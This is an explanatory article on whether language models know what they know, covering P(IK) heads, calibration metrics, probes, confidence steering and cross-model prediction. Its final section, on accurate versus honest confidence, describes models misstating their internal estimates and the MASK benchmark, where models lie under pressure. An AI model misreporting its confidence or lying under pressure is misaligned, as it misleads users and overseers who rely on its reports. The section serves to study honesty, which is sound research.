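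A model can be calibrated without knowing what it knows. A model that gets 60% of all questions right and outputs "60%" before each one is perfectly calibrated, like system A in the earlier example. It needs only its overall accuracy, which a developer could have written into its prompt.

Even calibration and good discrimination together don't show that a model knows what it knows. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both get 45 right, both get another 25 wrong, and each gets a different half of the remaining 30 right. A forecaster who knows only how hard each question is for models in general gives the three groups a 100%, 0% and 50% chance of a correct answer. For model A, these forecasts have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.95, and they fit model B equally well. The forecaster knows nothing about A in particular, but this shows only on the 30 questions where the models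 differ, where its AUROC is 0.5.

### Training a model to predict its own success

P(True) asks whether an answer is correct, which is a question about the world even when the model wrote the answer. Kadavath and colleagues designed P(IK), short for "I know", to ask about the model:

1. Sample 30 answers to each trivia question and count the right ones.
2. If 20 are right, add 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data.
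3. Give the language model an extra output, a "value head", which turns the activations at the last token of the question into a probability.
4. Fine-tune the model and the head together to predict the labels, using the negative log-likelihood as the loss.

The loss for this question is smallest when P(IK) is 20/30, or 67%. The table shows how well P(IK) worked for the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together. The AUROC measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from the rest.

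| Questions | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | Four tasks: AUROC | Four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (missing words in stories) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

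After training on trivia alone, the head gave a low P(IK) to nearly every LAMBADA question, whether or not the model could answer it. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 one gets by always saying 50%. A general signal for "I know this" should have carried over to LAMBADA without training examples from it, so the head had probably learned some cues that work only for trivia. But larger models generalised better.

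P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the head was trained only on bare questions. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Hints for mathematics problems also raised P(IK), correct hints more than wrong ones, while hints taken from other problems lowered it. The head had therefore learned more than a fixed list of difficult topics, but an outside observer who read the same prompt could make the same adjustments.

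A high P(IK) doesn't always reflect knowledge either. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. About three quarters of those numbers are composite, so a model can usually succeed by picking a number at random.

### Does a model predict itself better than others do?

To separate self-knowledge from general difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. They trained a P(IK) head on trivia for each model, then looked at the questions that only one of the models got right.

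| | 650 questions only A gets right | 826 questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was only about 6 percentage points more confident on the questions that it could answer itself. In a second experiment, each model was trained to predict both its own success and the other's. Model B predicted its own success better than model A predicted B's, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Both models predicted A's success equally well (0.863).

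Later work with larger models found that a model had no advantage in predicting its own correctness. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. But Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have done as well as either model. The result is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because the test can hardly reveal an advantage for Llama if neither model beats that baseline.

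When the predictors also saw Llama's answer, Qwen judged it better than Llama did, presumably because Qwen knew more of the right answers. Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the past successes and failures of eight models. It judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a copy trained only on Llama 3.1 8B's record. Much of what helps to predict one model's mistakes can therefore be learned from other models' records.

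In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of overlap can hide self-knowledge. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's on the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so any signal that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's.

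They therefore kept the same probes and tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On TriviaQA, a model's own activations had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, in the three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 0.022 in Qwen3-32B. On mathematics problems they had no advantage. The difference makes sense if the obscure facts a model has stored depend on its own training, while the difficulty of a calculation depends mostly on the calculation itself.

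The advantage is consistent but tiny. The published figures imply that the three smaller models' own probes had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these TriviaQA questions, which is close to guessing. The comparison also puts the outside model at a disadvantage because, by construction, it fails wherever the target succeeds. Any information in its activations about its own success is therefore misleading about the target's. But such information, if present, is itself a form of self-knowledge.

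The accuracy of other models can be a much better guide than a model's own confidence to which kinds of question the model should hand off. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) compared the two for models that answer questions about images. The model's own answer probabilities scored 0.22 as a guide, while the average accuracy of other models scored 0.84.

Researchers have run similar comparisons on how models describe or explain their behaviour, with conflicting results. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that a model's descriptions of itself fit other models about as well as they fit the model itself. The descriptions were stable when the models were asked again, so random variation doesn't explain the result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that when models from different families give the same answer, a model's own explanation helps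 predict its behaviour more than the other model's explanation does. Part of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which don't reason at length, also showed it. The two findings are compatible if a model has some access to the causes of a particular answer but little access to its general tendencies.

### One answer or the ability to answer

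Part of the confusion about self-knowledge comes from mixing two targets. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish response calibration, which compares confidence with the correctness of one answer, from capability calibration, which compares it with the share of right answers the model would give if it answered the question again and again. If this share is $\mu$ and the confidence is $s$, then

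$$\underbrace{\text{average of } (s - \text{correct})^2}_{\text{response}} = \underbrace{(s-\mu)^2}_{\text{capability}} + \mu(1-\mu)$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model gets a question right in 70% of attempts. A confidence of 70% has no capability error, but its average Brier score against single answers is still 0.21. For any one answer, the ideal confidence is 100% or 0%, because the answer is already right or wrong.

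P(IK) was trained with labels from 30 samples per question, so it already estimated capability, meaning how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. Estimating capability is a better test of self-knowledge than judging a finished answer, whose correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. Estimates of capability and of a single answer's correctness also have different uses. Yang and colleagues predicted whether at least one of 64 attempts at a mathematics problem would succeed. For Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error was 0.154 when they used the known result of a single attempt and 0.013 when they used a linear probe trained to estimate capability.

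Yang and colleagues estimated $\mu$ from 100 answers per question and compared each confidence score with a forecaster who picks a random number between 0 and 1. This baseline is easy to beat. By their own formula for the random forecaster, always stating the model's average success rate gives a Brier score at least 0.083 lower, and lower is better. On TriviaQA, the random forecaster scores 0.287 for Qwen3-8B, so the average rate would score 0.203 or lower. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence scored 0.246, so it was a worse guide to the model's ability on particular questions than the model's overall success rate. A linear probe on the same model's activations scored 0.116.

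### Separating insight from skill

Psychologists distinguish success at a task from metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to monitor that success. AUROC is an imperfect measure of this ability because it also depends on how good someone is at the task.

In signal detection theory, a model of decisions under noise, an observer's AUROC depends on how hard the task is, even if its confidence uses all the evidence. In a task with two options, $d'$ is the distance between the average evidence when one option is correct and the average when the other is, measured in standard deviations. An unbiased observer with a $d'$ of 2 gets 84% of the answers right, and if its confidence uses all the evidence, its AUROC is about 0.80. With a $d'$ of 1, an unbiased observer whose confidence also uses all the evidence gets 69% right and has an AUROC of about 0.66. Its AUROC is lower only because the task is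 harder for it.

To correct for this, researchers calculate meta-$d'$, the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. As *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains, the ratio

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

is 1 when confidence uses all the information available for the decision. If the observer with a $d'$ of 2 had an AUROC of only 0.66, its meta-$d'$ would be about 1 and its ratio 0.5.

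The paper recommends this framework for AI systems wherever it applies, but acknowledges recent doubts that the ratio is independent of skill. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) objects that the method doesn't suit open-ended questions, because the model isn't choosing between two options. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options means both numbers come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does.

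Where the method applies, it can measure how much of the information behind an answer also informs the confidence. It can't show that this information is about the model, because an efficient observer may be relying on how clear or difficult each question is.

### Correctness in the activations

A model's activations may contain information that is missing from its stated confidence. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes on activations recorded after a model had read a question but before it wrote anything. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia also predicted whether a model would answer other sets of factual questions correctly, and did so better than the models' stated predictions. "I don't know" answers correlated strongly with the probes' scores.

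A model sometimes seems to encode the correct answer internally even when it writes a wrong one (Orgad et al., 2025, cited by Ashuach et al.). Asking about the relevant facts separately can also reveal knowledge that a model didn't use. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave models a choice between two candidates, then asked separately about the facts needed to rule one out and accept the other. One version of Claude answered both separate questions correctly in 76% of cases, but chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors.

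However, according to Ashuach and colleagues, Seo and colleagues (2025) found that much of the probes' accuracy comes from superficial patterns in the questions, and Chi and colleagues (2025) found that a model's internal states look the same when it retrieves a wrong fact as when it retrieves the right one. Researchers can test for such shortcuts by comparing probes with a predictor that uses only the words and the lengths of the question and answer, as *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) does.

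Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that a simple classifier can extract the information from the model's activations. The probe learns which pattern of activations means "correct" from labels the researchers supply, and the model itself may never use that pattern.

### Does a model act on its confidence?

To find out whether a model uses its confidence, researchers have to change that confidence and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers.

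They first measured GPT-4o's confidence when it had to choose an answer, using token probabilities corrected by temperature scaling. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those on which it had been less confident. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did, which they measured by how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options reordered. But confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, and these results are only correlations.

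The causal experiment used Gemma 3 27B, because the researchers needed access to its activations:

1. Choose 25 questions that the model answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it answered correctly with low confidence.
2. Subtract the average activations for the second group from those for the first. The result is a "steering vector" that points towards high confidence.
3. Add a small multiple of this vector to the activations while the model answers 500 other questions, or subtract it to lower confidence.

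Without steering, the model abstained on 28% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

This is better evidence than a correlation, but the vector may represent more than confidence. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option, so the vector may include a direct tendency to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence, but their measure of those changes also includes the probability of abstaining, which is almost the outcome they want to explain.

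In a further test, they told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. Such thresholds had had little effect on Moon's small open models, but GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. It still abstained far too often. With a threshold of only 46%, it abstained about half the time when it was 80% confident. The threshold had little effect on Gemma until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and chose the one that worked best.

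The study also found that in all four models tested, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities. This is surprising because stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma's activations just before the answer contained information about both measures of confidence, but they predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and any further information they held about correctness did not help to predict abstention. The model seems to act on an estimate of its chances of being right, without special access to whether that estimate is correct.

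### Two readings of the evidence

On a functional reading, a model has self-knowledge if an internal state carries information about its chances of success and guides the model's behavior. It doesn't matter if another model could predict that success equally well, just as a fuel gauge is useful to a driver even if a mechanic could measure the fuel as accurately from outside. This reading fits the findings that P(IK) responds sensibly to documents and hints, that probes trained on trivia work on other factual questions, and that steering changes how often a model abstains.

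A sceptic could explain all these results by saying that the model has learned which questions are hard and judges itself as it would any other model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which a model must report on its own state more accurately than another model that sees the same prompt and output. Most of the comparisons above show no such advantage or a very small one. Even a model that acts on its confidence, for example by abstaining, may be using only a general estimate of difficulty.

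There is good evidence that models have self-knowledge in the functional sense of a usable estimate of their own success, at least for short factual questions. There is much less evidence for privileged knowledge, and most of it comes from factual recall in small models. Someone who only wants to filter answers can ignore this dispute and use whichever predictor works best. The dispute matters more for a model that can answer questions no other model can. An outside predictor relies on what models have in common, so it will be least reliable where that model differs from the others, and so far models' own signals have been weak there too.

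### Accurate confidence and honest confidence

Self-knowledge also differs from honesty. A model may have an accurate estimate and misreport it, or sincerely report a false belief. The table gives four invented cases in which we can read the model's internal estimate.

| Internal estimate | Stated confidence | Actual success rate | Calibrated statement? | Honest statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
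| 60% | 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 95% | 60% | No | No |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | No | Yes |
| 60% | 80% | 80% | Yes | No |

In the second case, training might have taught the model that people prefer confident answers. In the third, the model might have learned a common misconception. The last case is the biggest problem for treating calibration as evidence of honesty, because the model's statements are perfectly calibrated but misrepresent its own estimate. Training that rewards accurate stated confidence can't distinguish this case from the first, since it compares the statement only with the outcome.

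In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) make a related distinction between truthfulness, which means not stating falsehoods, and honesty, which means not stating what one believes to be false. They propose standards for truthfulness, partly because outsiders can check a statement more easily than a belief. Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" more broadly, to cover truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness. But they acknowledge that they didn't study deception, and that deliberate deception by a model would undermine simple measurements of its self-evaluation.

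The MASK benchmark (2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy. It uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, whether or not the belief is true. Larger models were more accurate on the benchmark but not more honest. Because the method infers beliefs from the model's own answers, a model that gave the same false answer to the neutral questions and under pressure would look honest but mistaken.
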